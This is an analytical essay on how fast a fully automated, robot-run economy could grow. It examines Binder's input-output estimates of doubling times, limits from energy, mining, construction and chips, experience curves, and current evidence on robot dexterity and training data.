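The answer depends on how many hours a week the machines run. In the two-industry example, running every machine twice as long would double its output and raise growth from 0.9 to 1.9, or to 1.8 if the machines also wore out twice as fast. Binder uses four levels, based mainly on a Census survey of how close factories are to their capacity:

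- At current hours, factories run as they do now.
- At full production, no machine stands idle during the shifts that factories already work.
- At emergency hours, factories run day and night as in wartime, but still stop for maintenance and tool changes.
- The theoretical maximum is 168 hours a week with no stops at all.

Binder expects an economy run by robots to fall between the last two. He counts wear by the year. Counting it by the hour of use instead would lower his growth rate at emergency hours by only about 0.025.

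### Robots and computing in place of workers

Binder adds robots and computers to what each industry needs. He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000, works around the clock and replaces about four full-time workers who each cost $70,000 a year. On these assumptions, about $0.10 worth of robots can do manual work that now costs $1 a year.

Every robot also needs computing, and so does the AI that replaces office workers. Binder uses the same estimate as Erdil and Besiroglu, that 10^15 operations per second are enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and would replace about 130 workers. That comes to roughly $0.05 of data-centre capital for each dollar of yearly labour.

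These costs lower the growth rate at emergency hours from 0.85 to 0.79. In the resulting economy, robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%.

This is also why a robot that pays for itself in six weeks does not make the economy double in six weeks. The doubling time depends on all the capital the economy has to reproduce, and robots are a small part of it. Suppose that each dollar of output in the two-industry example takes $0.30 of manual labour, and that robots worth $0.03 can do that work. The mills then need $0.83 of machines and robots per dollar of output, and the factories need $0.63, so growth falls from 0.90 to 0.86. Robots that paid for themselves in three weeks would raise it to 0.88. Even free robots would only raise it to 0.90, because the other machines would still take nine months to double.

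A tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing would matter more. Binder's growth rate at emergency hours would fall to 0.46, and the doubling time would rise from under 11 months to 18. At current hours the rate would be 0.33, with a doubling time of just over two years. By his own figures, the increase would cut growth by more than 40%, although he wrote in his August article that it would not affect growth significantly.

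The cost of computing is especially uncertain, because the plausible range for the brain estimate spans a factor of 10,000. If AI needed a hundred times as much computing as Binder assumes, replacing $1 of yearly labour would take about $5 of data-centre capital. In the two-industry example, this would lower growth to about 0.2, and doubling would take more than three years. With chips that last five years, such an AI would cost roughly as much as the people it replaced. So AI could compete with human workers on cost and still be much too expensive for annual doubling. Binder expects this stage to be short, because he argues that even if the first AGI cost as much as human labour, it would cost a fraction of that within a year.

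### How fast the economy could double

In the table, each row adds one more cost to the row above. The first four columns of figures are growth rates per year.

| Costs included | Current hours | Full production | Emergency hours | 168 hours a week | Doubling time at emergency hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: labour is free | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 11 months |
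| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 12 months |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 14 months |

With all of these costs, the doubling time ranges from about 18 months at current hours to 9 months at the theoretical maximum. It would be longer if people consumed part of the output.

The result is not peculiar to the American accounts. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser tables and current hours. He discounts the figures for Ireland, where multinational companies' accounting inflates output, and for the United Kingdom, where the capital data look faulty. The other rates range from 0.39 in Germany, which means doubling in 1.8 years, to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54.

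### Mining and energy

For the third row, Binder assumes that mines and wells need twice as much capital per dollar of output as they do now. Miners use the best deposits first, and when the share of metal in the ore halves, they must process twice as much rock to get the same amount of metal. Copper ore averaged about 2% copper in 1900 and about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that an economy five times the present size would mine ore with 0.25% copper, and one ten times the size would mine ore with 0.15%. At around 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains, and the energy needed to extract it may increase by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

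Even so, costlier metals would barely slow the growth, because mining them takes a small part of the economy's capital. If mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed 20 times as much capital, the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75. Manufacturers could also replace copper with aluminium in most electrical equipment, though the equipment would be somewhat larger.

Oil and gas have a much larger effect. A tenfold increase in their capital needs would lower growth from 0.79 to 0.41. The world has used about 1,570 billion barrels of oil, and companies could recover about 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that doubling the capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. The remaining oil is enough for one doubling, but not for two or three with today's methods. Natural gas would last longer than oil, and coal much longer.

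The third row is also meant to cover the cost of replacing fossil fuels, but it looks too optimistic. Binder modelled an all-electric economy separately, using projected costs for 2030. That economy's growth rate is 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and batteries, compared with 0.70 in the table. At 2023 costs, solar panels and batteries give 0.37. The batteries store only four hours of electricity, which would not last through a winter night, and the figures leave out construction lags. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would therefore need about a year and a half to double, and probably longer, while the 14 months in the table fit one that keeps burning gas and coal. Binder's August article is closer to the longer estimate, with doubling times "closer to two years than one" for an economy that electrifies at today's costs.

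### Construction lags

Construction delays slow growth here, as they do in the Forethought figures. If every machine in the two-industry example took half a year to come into use, growth would fall from 0.90 to 0.63.

Binder assumes an average lag before use of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Builders add materials gradually, so the average lag for a building is about half its construction time, and six months corresponds to a project of about a year. Most factories now take one to two years to build. Binder thinks that robot crews working day and night could finish them in three to six months. As an example of current best practice, he cites Tesla's Shanghai factory, which he says took 168 days to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse put it at ten months.

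His results don't depend on such fast construction. At emergency hours and without the extra mining costs, a lag of three months for equipment and one year for buildings gives a growth rate of 0.57. If the lag for buildings is two years, which corresponds to four-year projects, the rate is 0.47, and the economy doubles in about a year and a half. Each extra year of delay lowers the growth rate by less than the one before, because a slower economy grows less during the wait.

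Binder applies these lags equally to buildings in every industry, although a power station or a mine may take much longer to build than a warehouse.

### Starting from today's economy

If the economy grew at these rates, machinery would rise from 1.1% of output today to 17%, construction from 4.7% to 19.5%, and basic metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long this shift would take.

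Binder starts with a simple version of the calculation, in which investors put a fixed share of GDP each year into an automated sector that also reinvests everything it makes. If they invest 13% of GDP, about what the United States now spends on physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest 0.1%, doubling takes about twelve. The second investment is 130 times smaller, but the automated sector makes up the difference by doubling seven times, which takes about seven years. Reluctant investors could therefore delay an industrial explosion by several years, but a small group of enthusiasts would be enough to start one.

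For a more detailed estimate, he combines the industries into 71 groups and has a computer find the fastest path from today's economy. The calculation assumes that no industry can produce more than its existing capital allows, that people keep consuming as much as they do now, and that trade with other countries stays at its present level. The fastest path is nearly the same whatever goods the planner ultimately wants. The economy first shifts to the mix of industries that grows fastest, and switches to the desired goods only near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey can likewise save time by detouring to a fast road.

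Binder measures progress by the output of utilities, mostly electricity and gas, since every other industry needs energy. Machinery and metals output can double within months because those industries are such a small part of today's economy. Utilities take longer because they are already large and power stations need a lot of capital for each dollar of output.

At emergency hours, with no construction lags and as much reinvestment as possible, utilities output doubles in 2.4 years, again 1.4 years later, and a third time 1.1 years after that. At current hours, the first doubling takes 4.3 years. It also takes 4.3 years at emergency hours if the economy invests half its output and new capital takes half a year to come into use. The second doubling then takes 2.3 years. Binder summarises this as electricity doubling in about four years and again in another two. The first doubling is the slowest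 because it includes a one-time rearrangement of the economy.

The number of robots rises from near zero, passes 20 million around the fourth year, and reaches the hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder doesn't think making robots would slow the rest of the expansion, because factories need few robots compared with their other capital.

Converting existing buildings and machines would save at most a few months. Shulman's car plants may be a good place to begin, but most of the capital a fast-growing economy would not need is housing, shops and hospitals, which people still use.

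The computer's path is faster than a real transition would be. It accounts for future shortages in each industry, so it never builds a mill before there is ore for it. Real investors would have to learn about shortages from prices. Binder expects them to bid against each other for machinery and construction workers, which would make physical goods more expensive at first and might draw more people into factory work while the boom lasted. The model also begins with full automation available in every industry at once. Binder acknowledges that investors may hesitate and that early automated construction may be slow. But companies may already have built up their machinery industries by the time full automation is possible, which would shorten the transition.

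### Dollars instead of tonnes

The tables record dollars rather than physical quantities such as tonnes of steel, but prices don't affect the calculated growth rate as long as all buyers pay the same price for the same product. If the price of steel doubled in the two-industry example, each dollar of machines would contain $0.80 of steel instead of $0.40, but each dollar of steel would need only $0.40 of machines instead of $0.80. The growth rate would still be 0.9.

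Every industry in the tables sells a mixture of products, and tables with fewer industries group more products together. This grouping does not seem to exaggerate growth. When Binder reduces the American tables from 398 industries to 71, the growth rate with free labour at current hours falls from 0.61 to 0.57. However, this comparison tests only the data on materials. The capital accounts cover only about 70 industries, so Binder gives each of his 398 the average capital needs of the larger industry to which it belongs. More detailed capital data could raise or lower the result.

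The capital accounts may also make growth look faster than it would be, because they value machines after subtracting depreciation. An old press may be worth half its original price and still stamp as many panels as a new one, so a new factory with the same capacity as an old one would cost more than the old one's value in the accounts. If the machines in the two-industry example are worth two-thirds of their price when new but still work as well as ever, growth would be between 0.57 and 0.67 rather than 0.90, depending on how soon the machines break down. Binder does not discuss this problem, but he does point out an error in the opposite direction. Part of the recorded depreciation reflects obsolescence, and machines would not become obsolete if technology stood still.

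Binder also treats the United States as a closed economy, so the calculation counts imported machines as if American factories had made them with typical American methods. This is reasonable for trucks, but it may be badly wrong for specialised equipment that only one or two foreign companies know how to make. Binder wrote the appendices, which contain most of these details, with heavy AI assistance and describes them as less polished than the main text.

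### Are chips a bottleneck?

Averaging the capital data matters most for chipmaking. Chip plants are among the most expensive factories in the world, but the calculation uses the same capital per dollar of output for them as for the electronics industry as a whole.

A commenter on Part 1 had expected advanced chips to be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital, and thought that doubling their production every year with current technology might be difficult. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips are a small part of the capital an economy needs, and that owners could make up for long lead times by expanding the industry more. He was sceptical of a bottleneck but had not investigated it in detail, and he conceded that one might be "hidden within a larger sector". The commenter still thought it plausible that chips would hold growth back, perhaps after the fourth doubling if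 not the first, depending on whether much more money could expand such a complex industry quickly. Another participant suggested that the problem might be limited to the most advanced chips, which require machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, since older types would be much easier to make in large numbers.

To test Binder's reply in the two-industry example, suppose that each dollar of machines also contains $0.03 of chips, and that chip plants need $3 of machines per dollar of yearly output, five times as much as machine factories. Growth falls only from 0.90 to 0.82, which supports Binder's point about cost. If machines for chip plants also take two years to come into use, growth falls to 0.65. The owners can expand the industry early, as he proposes, but they have to order plants for an economy 3.7 times the present size, and these orders take up a quarter of all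 new machines instead of a twelfth. A small industry with long delays can therefore slow the whole economy noticeably, though in this example the economy still doubles in about 13 months.

The numbers in this test are invented, and in it more money always buys more chip plants after a fixed delay, which is what the commenter doubted. If only one company can make a necessary machine, and it depends on suppliers that are just as specialised, the delay could grow with the size of the order. Binder's tables cannot settle this, because they don't show that company or its suppliers separately.

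Other work on chip production deals mostly with a world that still needs human workers. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (2025), conclude that a shortage of skilled people will limit how much chipmakers can expand over the next decade, although they consider a significant expansion plausible. Full automation would, by definition, remove this shortage. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* considers an AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed, and suggests that chip production would contribute very little to further AI progress. People would still do the physical work in that case, so the argument applies to the years before Binder's scenario begins.

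Chips would also become a larger part of the problem if AI needed much more computing than Binder assumes. He accepts that a thousandfold higher computing cost "could be a strong drag on economic growth", and in the two-industry example it would make the economy shrink. But nobody would replace workers with AI at that price, and he expects the cost to fall quickly.

### Assuming full automation

The tables record how much an industry pays its workers, but not what the workers do. Binder replaces each dollar of manual wages with the same ten cents' worth of robots, whether the worker sweeps a floor or adjusts a chipmaking machine. If robots could not do some essential task, the calculation would not show it. The calculation is therefore evidence for the second of the three claims about an industrial explosion, that growth is fast once the loop closes, but not for the first, that the loop can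 close.

The growth rate depends mainly on automating manufacturing, construction, mining and utilities. Binder still includes the services that these industries buy today, such as data centres' spending on advertising and real estate. Part 5 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes the calculation as a "very naive version" of a self-replicating economy, because it changes only who does the work. An automated economy would probably drop many of these expenses and redesign its factories, and Parts 3 and 4 of the series estimate how much faster it could then grow.

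Vasco Grilo, who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, fairly concludes that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". The analyses give no probability or date for full automation, and Binder writes that no one knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

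## Faster production methods and better technology

Binder's one-year doubling time in Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* is based on American production methods from 2017. Growth would speed up if owners switched to other known methods or if someone invented better ones. Binder expects both in his August article. He thinks the assumption of fixed technology would fail within a few doublings, by which time AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones.

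### Methods for cheap labour

Companies chose their current methods when workers were expensive and borrowing was cheap. Binder estimates that in an automated economy, robots and computers would do a worker's job for about 8% of the wage, while machines would be so productive that using one for a year would cost much of its purchase price. Part 3 of his series calculates how four changes in method would affect the growth rate.

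The simplest gain comes from no longer paying for things that only people need. A mining company, for example, pays for workers' lunches, managers' offices, payroll, truck cabs, locker rooms and car parks. Binder removes the cost of lunches and offices entirely and cuts the cost of vehicles and industrial buildings by 10%. Offices account for most of the saving. Assuming fast construction, these changes raise the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 per year. He trusts this gain most because a site without people doesn't need an office. He is less sure how much legal and accounting work exists only to manage staff, and calls his figure for it a crude estimate.

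AI could also run every plant as well as the better ones are run now. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder attributes about a third of the spread to management, research, information technology and workers' education, all of which AI could supply. The rest reflects pricing, location and measurement error. That leaves a gain of roughly 12% in manufacturing, and he assumes 10% elsewhere. Half of the gain comes from saving labour, which hardly matters once labour is cheap.

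This is far less than the two- to fourfold gain on which Forethought bases its doubling time of a year or less. If AI could close only a third of a threefold gap between companies, output would rise by 44%, and Forethought's manufacturing figures would give a doubling time of about a year and a half. Binder's lower figure seems safer because he tries to separate what good management can change from what it can't.

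Cheaper, shorter-lived machines would help more. The yearly cost of owning a machine is roughly its price times (r + d), where r is the return the owner could earn elsewhere and d is the share of the machine that wears out each year. At a return of 5%, a $100,000 machine that lasts 30 years costs about $8,300 a year, while an $80,000 version that lasts 10 years costs $12,000, so companies build machines to last. In an economy that grows at 0.7 per year, the return is also about 0.7. The durable machine then costs about $73,000 a year and the flimsy one $64,000, so the flimsy one is the better choice. Binder asked the AI model Claude how much cheaper engineers could make each kind of equipment by shortening its life. No measurements support Claude's answers. Foundations, power lines and aircraft leave little room for savings.

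The last change is to use more labour with each machine, such as by having a crew of robots with simple tools do the work of an elaborate production line. Binder relies on studies of how companies respond to small changes in wages, and applies them to a fall in wages of more than 90%. He warns against taking the resulting numbers too seriously.

### What a 1947 steel mill could add

Input-output tables imply that, if labour were free, American industry could reproduce itself less than half as fast as it could have in 1947, because companies have spent seven decades replacing workers with machinery. Binder compares a 1947 steel mill that employs fifty people with a 2017 mill that employs five but needs far more machinery per tonne of steel. If cheap robots did the work, the 1947 mill would be more economical.

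This lets him estimate the value of labour-heavy methods without relying on the wage studies. He found 97 industries whose products he could compare over time, and had a computer choose the cheapest way to make each product from the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. For robots and chips, it could use only the 2017 table. Choosing a method also means using its whole supply chain, so a 1972 aluminium smelter also requires 1972 builders and law firms.

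| Methods, with fast construction | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods, with robots in place of workers | 0.68 | 12 months |
| The same, with nothing bought or built for people | 0.88 | 9 months |
| All four changes | 1.28–1.41 | 6 months |
| Older methods for the most comparable goods, and nothing for people | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Older methods for all 97 industries, nothing for people, better management and short-lived machines | 1.69–1.84 | 5 months |

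Binder's central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The lower half of that range has better support. The rate of 1.12 depends only on removing offices and similar costs, and on comparing goods that statisticians count in physical units such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours. Rates above 1.6 also depend on comparing inflation-adjusted sales, mostly of machinery, and the price indexes used for that adjustment can easily miss new capabilities that machine tools gained between 1987 and 2017.

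All of these rates assume that people consume nothing, and Binder did not recalculate the effect of poorer ores. The rates also assume that the economy keeps burning fossil fuels. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a rate of 1.15 for an economy with robots and no offices, before construction delays. Powering the same economy with present-day solar panels would lower the rate to 0.48, a doubling time of about 17 months. With today's technology, giving up fossil fuels would therefore slow growth more than getting rid of offices would speed it up.

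### Why delays matter more in a fast economy

Better methods raise A, the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, but a construction delay of T years cancels part of the gain. As with Forethought's figures, the growth rate is

g = A e^(−gT).

With a six-month delay, raising A from 1 to 10 raises the growth rate g only from 0.70 to 2.65 per year. This is because owners paid for the factories that open today six months ago, when the economy was smaller, and the faster the economy grows, the smaller it was then. At a growth rate of 2.65 per year, the economy six months ago was only 27% of its present size.

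| Machines built per machine per year (A) | Doubling time with no delay | With a one-month delay | With a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 months | 9.0 months | 11.8 months |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 4.8 months | 7.3 months |
| 10 | 25 days | 6 weeks | 3.1 months |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 13 days | 6 weeks |

Once machines are very productive, faster construction helps as much as better machines. If A is 10, cutting the construction delay from six months to one raises g from 2.65 to 6.0. Keeping the six-month delay and making the machines ten times as productive (A = 100) raises g to 5.7.

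Binder's rates for fast construction allow no time for permits and assume the shortest building times anyone has achieved. He also leaves out waiting lists. Buyers may wait years for a power transformer, but he counts only the three months or so that a factory needs to make one. This is right for an economy in which every industry has grown in proportion, but at the start of a boom, when everyone wants transformers at once, waiting for them would delay construction. Some steps also can't be rushed, because concrete has to harden and a new furnace lining cracks if it heats up too fast.

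### Learning by producing

New technology could raise A without a change in the cost of labour. One way to estimate how quickly is to use the experience curve, the tendency of unit cost to fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The price of solar panels, for example, has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of installed capacity, according to Scientific American's *AI’s Power Needs Will Destroy the Renewable Energy Revolution*, so about three doublings halve the price.

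Halving the cost of robots and factories would roughly double the growth rate, but Forethought found no trustworthy estimate of how robot costs fall as cumulative production grows. ARK Invest, an investment firm, estimates that they halve with each doubling of cumulative production, but it did not publish its raw data. Davidson and Hadshar therefore looked at other industries and concluded that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. The figure for the whole economy is three. The cost of computer chips halved with every fifth of a doubling in cumulative production, but Davidson and Hadshar treat chips as an outlier.

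Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months. The total is

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years,

after which output is formally infinite. In general, if the growth rate doubles after every n doublings, the total is 2n years. When the improvement is continuous instead of coming in steps, infinity arrives even sooner, after 4.3 years in the case of three doublings.

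Nothing physical becomes infinite, and several limits, including construction delays, would apply well before the sixth year. If factories always take six months to come into use and A doubles after every three doublings, growth still accelerates, but output stays finite at every date. Fifteen doublings take about 7.6 years, compared with 5.8 years without the delay.

Learning also takes time. The known experience curves cover years or decades, during which engineers tested each generation of a product before designing the next. If production doubled every month, they would have much less time for this between doublings. More engineers would help only up to a point. In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, the economist Phil Trammell gives the example of an assembly line. Adding engineers speeds up its improvement, but even an infinite number of them could make only so much progress in five minutes.

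Some inputs do not get cheaper with experience. After inflation, coal, oil and gas cost about as much as they did 140 years ago, according to research described in Volts' *Learning curves will lead to extremely cheap clean energy*. If half the cost of new machinery followed the experience curve and the other half never fell, the total cost could fall by at most half, so the growth rate could at most double. Forethought acknowledges this risk and notes that switching to alternatives that get cheaper faster with experience, such as from coal to solar power, might remove it.

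Costs have fallen in most industries since 1947, yet Binder's tables show that the economy now takes longer to reproduce itself. Much of the saving was in labour, which would be cheap in an automated economy anyway. An experience curve measured at human wages may therefore overstate how much faster machines would get at making machines. Engineers in an automated economy would have strong reason to save machinery instead of labour, and might find savings nobody has looked for, but there is no experience curve for that kind of progress.

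### Starting from robots or from all of industry

Forethought uses experience curves to estimate how short doubling times could become before the number of robots reaches a limit on Earth. It starts from the 100,000 or fewer humanoid robots that manufacturers had produced by 2025. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 2 × 10^17 watts. If 5% of that powered robots that use 100 watts each, about as much as a human body, there could be 10^14 of them, a billion times as many as today. If the doubling time falls tenfold with each thousandfold increase in production, a billionfold increase would shorten it from a year to a few hours. With a slower curve it would fall to a few days, and with the fastest one to less than a second.

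This result depends mostly on the starting point. A billionfold increase takes 30 doublings, but in the early ones humanoids are a negligible part of industry. Steel mills, mines and power stations also have to multiply, and much of the learning in those industries has already happened. Suppose that steelmakers have produced 30 times their present yearly output over their history, and that output begins to double every year. Cumulative production would take about four and a half years to double, and by then yearly output would have grown 22-fold. So few humanoid robots have been built that their cumulative production doubles along with their yearly output. Davidson and Hadshar call the omission of factories and other machines one big uncertainty in their calculation.

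The calculation can also start from the energy use of the whole economy, though Forethought did not do this. People now use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10^13 watts. Forethought's ceiling of 10^16 watts is 500 times higher, or about nine doublings. If the first doubling takes one year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, energy use reaches the ceiling in five and a quarter years. By then, the doubling time has fallen to an eighth of a year, or roughly six weeks. The next table repeats the calculation for faster and slower curves, again with a first doubling of one year.

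| Doublings needed to halve cost | Where Forethought's sources find this | Years to formal infinity | Doubling time at 500 times today's energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ARK Invest's figure for robots; the fastest hardware and chemical products | 2 | 18 hours |
| 3 | The whole economy | 6 | 6–7 weeks |
| 5 | The slowest of a mostly electrical group | 10 | 15 weeks |
| 10 | The slowest chemical, energy and farm products | 20 | 6 months |

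Even these figures are biased towards fast growth, because they count every doubling of output as a doubling of experience and leave out construction delays. But they are also based on the assumption that energy use grows in proportion to industry. If machines became more efficient, industry could grow further within the same energy limit and gain more experience along the way. Six weeks is therefore a rough figure, but far more defensible than a few hours.

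### How fast solar power could reproduce itself

Energy also limits growth more directly, because a power system has to generate the energy used to expand it. The time it takes to generate enough to build a second system is its energy payback time, and the doubling time is at least 0.69 times as long. Today's utility-scale solar panels have a payback time of about a year, mainly because manufacturers build them to last for decades. In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designs a system to last one year. Its panels are plastic films that robots unroll and staple to the ground, with two light-absorbing layers, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. With batteries that store energy by turning rust into iron, and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system has a payback time of about 10 days. Counting the energy used to build its factories raises this to 19 days, which gives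 a doubling time of 13 days. Construction and processing delays raise the doubling time to 16 days. Across four designs, with up to twelve days of transport at each link in the supply chain, the shortest possible doubling time ranges from about ten days to a month.

The design is not ready to build, because nobody makes the panels at scale and the battery catalyst has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Binder worked out the components with Claude's help, and Claude estimated the figures for the factories. But the conclusion does not depend much on unusually light factories, since the system could still double in 32 days with factories like today's. The system's panels would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, compared with the 18 terawatts the world uses now. Binder thinks seawater could supply more iodine, and that designs without caesium should be possible.

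The bound is on how quickly power could grow if nothing else held it back. It leaves out the production of robots, vehicles and most chips, which Binder thinks could be more of a constraint but finds harder to estimate from physics. With present methods, even free energy would raise his growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. The omission could matter a lot for advanced chips, whose wafers spend about 90 days in the plant by the figures in Part 3. If the economy doubled every 16 days, it would grow about fiftyfold while each batch was being made, and chipmakers would have to plan for that growth in advance. If AI cut the process to 30 days, as Binder assumes, they would still have to plan for an economy nearly four times as large.

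## General-purpose robots on real tasks: does dexterity follow from intelligence?

Binder's growth rates all assume robots that can do any manual job. No such robot exists, mainly because today's robots lack dexterity, the skill of handling objects. If dexterity comes with general intelligence, machines could take over manual work soon after office work. If it also requires touch sensors or years of practice data, AI could do all office work while people still did manual jobs such as wiring power stations.

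### The teleoperation argument

Binder argues that robots mainly lack a good controller, and his evidence is the record of remote control. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance at great cost. Machines with a human operator have done much more varied work. The operator only sends the machine commands, and an AI could send the same ones.

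Operating a machine from a distance is a remote job, so an AI that can do every remote job can do this one by definition. This makes the argument sound but partly circular. An AI might replace nearly all accountants and programmers years before it could control a robotic arm well enough to make a repair, and many people would call it AGI in the meantime. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI models for robots, gives a reason to expect such a delay. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. For example, language models can solve Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level but can't write down the answer with a pencil.

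Binder also argues that intelligence can make up for poor hands. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. Many tasks need dexterity only because engineers designed them for human hands. A robot doesn't have to grip a drill and pull its trigger if someone mounts the drill on its arm. The hooks are good evidence that a skilled mind can do a lot with two fingers, although the wearer still feels the load in the arm and shoulder.

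### Brooks's objection

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that humanoid robots will not learn to use their hands from video. Figure and Tesla, which make humanoids, were training them largely on recordings of people doing chores. Machine learning had already succeeded with speech, images and text, but Brooks pointed out that engineers had spent decades working out how to record and transmit those signals so that a distant person could understand them. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record, store and play back touch.

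A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes a laboratory video in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

The video shows that touch helps, but she still lit the match, even though she had not practised without feeling. A robot four times slower than a person could make up most of the difference by working around the clock. However, she could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the force in her muscles, which a robot trained only on video has not learned to do.

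One reader of the essay mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk, and that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires. Nobody who lacks touch, for example, can reach into a bag and pick out the right object without looking.

Brooks also doubts the hardware. Researchers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but none strong and durable enough for industry, where grippers with two parallel jaws have dominated since the 1960s. Full-size walking robots are dangerous when they fall, because doubling a robot's height multiplies its mass, and the energy needed to balance it, by about eight. He advises people to stay three metres away from them.

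He concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years off. But he told another reader that he had no objection to robots that learn from other sensors, and he expects plenty of specialised robots with wheels, grippers or suction cups within 15 years. His own company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in this forecast. Still, an industrial explosion could use such machines, and falls would be much less of a problem in a fenced factory without people.

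### How robot models produce movements

Most current robot models are vision-language-action models. Developers start with a language model that can interpret images, then train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes the first of these, Google's RT-2, which learned from 130,000 robot demonstrations in 2023. RT-2 takes a written instruction and a camera image and produces numbers for the gripper's position and rotation. The robot moves, the camera takes another image, and the cycle repeats.

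The language model supplies general knowledge that the robot recordings lack. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a test in which researchers told RT-2 to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift. The robot grabbed the can and moved it toward her photograph, although she had never appeared in its robot data. But the largest version of RT-2 could issue only one to three commands a second, which is too slow for many tasks.

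Later models are smaller and produce a whole sequence of movements at once. Physical Intelligence's π0 takes 73 milliseconds to plan one second of motion, according to Understanding Robots. The company's newer π0.7 combines a 4-billion-parameter language model with a separate 860-million-parameter network that generates the movements, as The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* explains. These small models are faster than the largest language models but worse at planning and at handling unfamiliar situations.

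To make the recordings, an operator typically controls the robot with a headset or by moving a duplicate of it, and repeats a 10- to 30-second task hundreds of times. The model learns to imitate the operator.

### The data gap

This kind of data is scarce. In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large vision-language model. The largest reported set of robot recordings was about one year long and took many teams most of a year to collect. At that rate, he calculates, robots will have as much data as chatbots in 100,000 years.

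Substitutes for data from real robots have serious flaws. Simulation works well for walking and flying, but an error of less than a millimetre in simulating contact can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software can't yet recover exact finger movements from it.

Goldberg doesn't expect the gap to last that long, and believes general-purpose robots will eventually arrive. His calculation uses a fixed rate of data collection, but a fleet of 100,000 robots recording day and night would gather 100,000 years of data in one year. The difficulty is finding useful and varied work for that many robots before they are good at it. Goldberg proposes starting with narrow jobs. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years from machines that sorted over 100 million packages.

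Figure is trying to close the gap by paying people to film themselves doing chores, and planned to spend a billion dollars on this in a year (Koetsier, 2026, *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore*). If filming cost $20 an hour, that would pay for about 5,700 years of recordings.

Early results suggest that such recordings help. Figure tested its robots in 30 unfamiliar homes on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. Robots whose model had first learned from the company's data on human behaviour completed 56% of trials, against 9% for robots with the same task-specific training but without that data, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. These are Figure's own measurements, but the comparison is well designed, and it counts against the idea that a robot can learn little from watching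 people. It is weaker evidence about touch. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, has pointed out that folding towels tolerates errors of one to three centimetres and needs no feeling in the fingers.

Robots may also need less data for each new task. In August 2026, the companies Generalist and Skild showed models that could do a task after seeing one human demonstration. But when Physical Intelligence opened its models to other developers in October, it still asked them to upload data from their own robots for further training (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026).

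### Independent tests

Few tests measure how fast and reliably a robot works. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that most benchmarks instead check whether a model can handle unfamiliar conditions.

One exception is *PhAIL*, by Arkhangelskiy (2026) of Positronic Robotics. It tested four publicly available robot models on moving wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another, all with the same arm and two-fingered gripper. The study recorded about 990 runs, including 396 in which a person controlled the arm remotely. The models ran in random order, and the person at the test station didn't know which one was active. The best model took about seven times as long per item as the remote human operator, counting each irrecoverable failure as four minutes.

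This result supports Binder's view of what holds robots back. The person used the same arm and gripper, so the sevenfold difference must come from the controller. But picking items from a bin is a simple job, so the comparison can't show whether the gripper is good enough to wire a motor.

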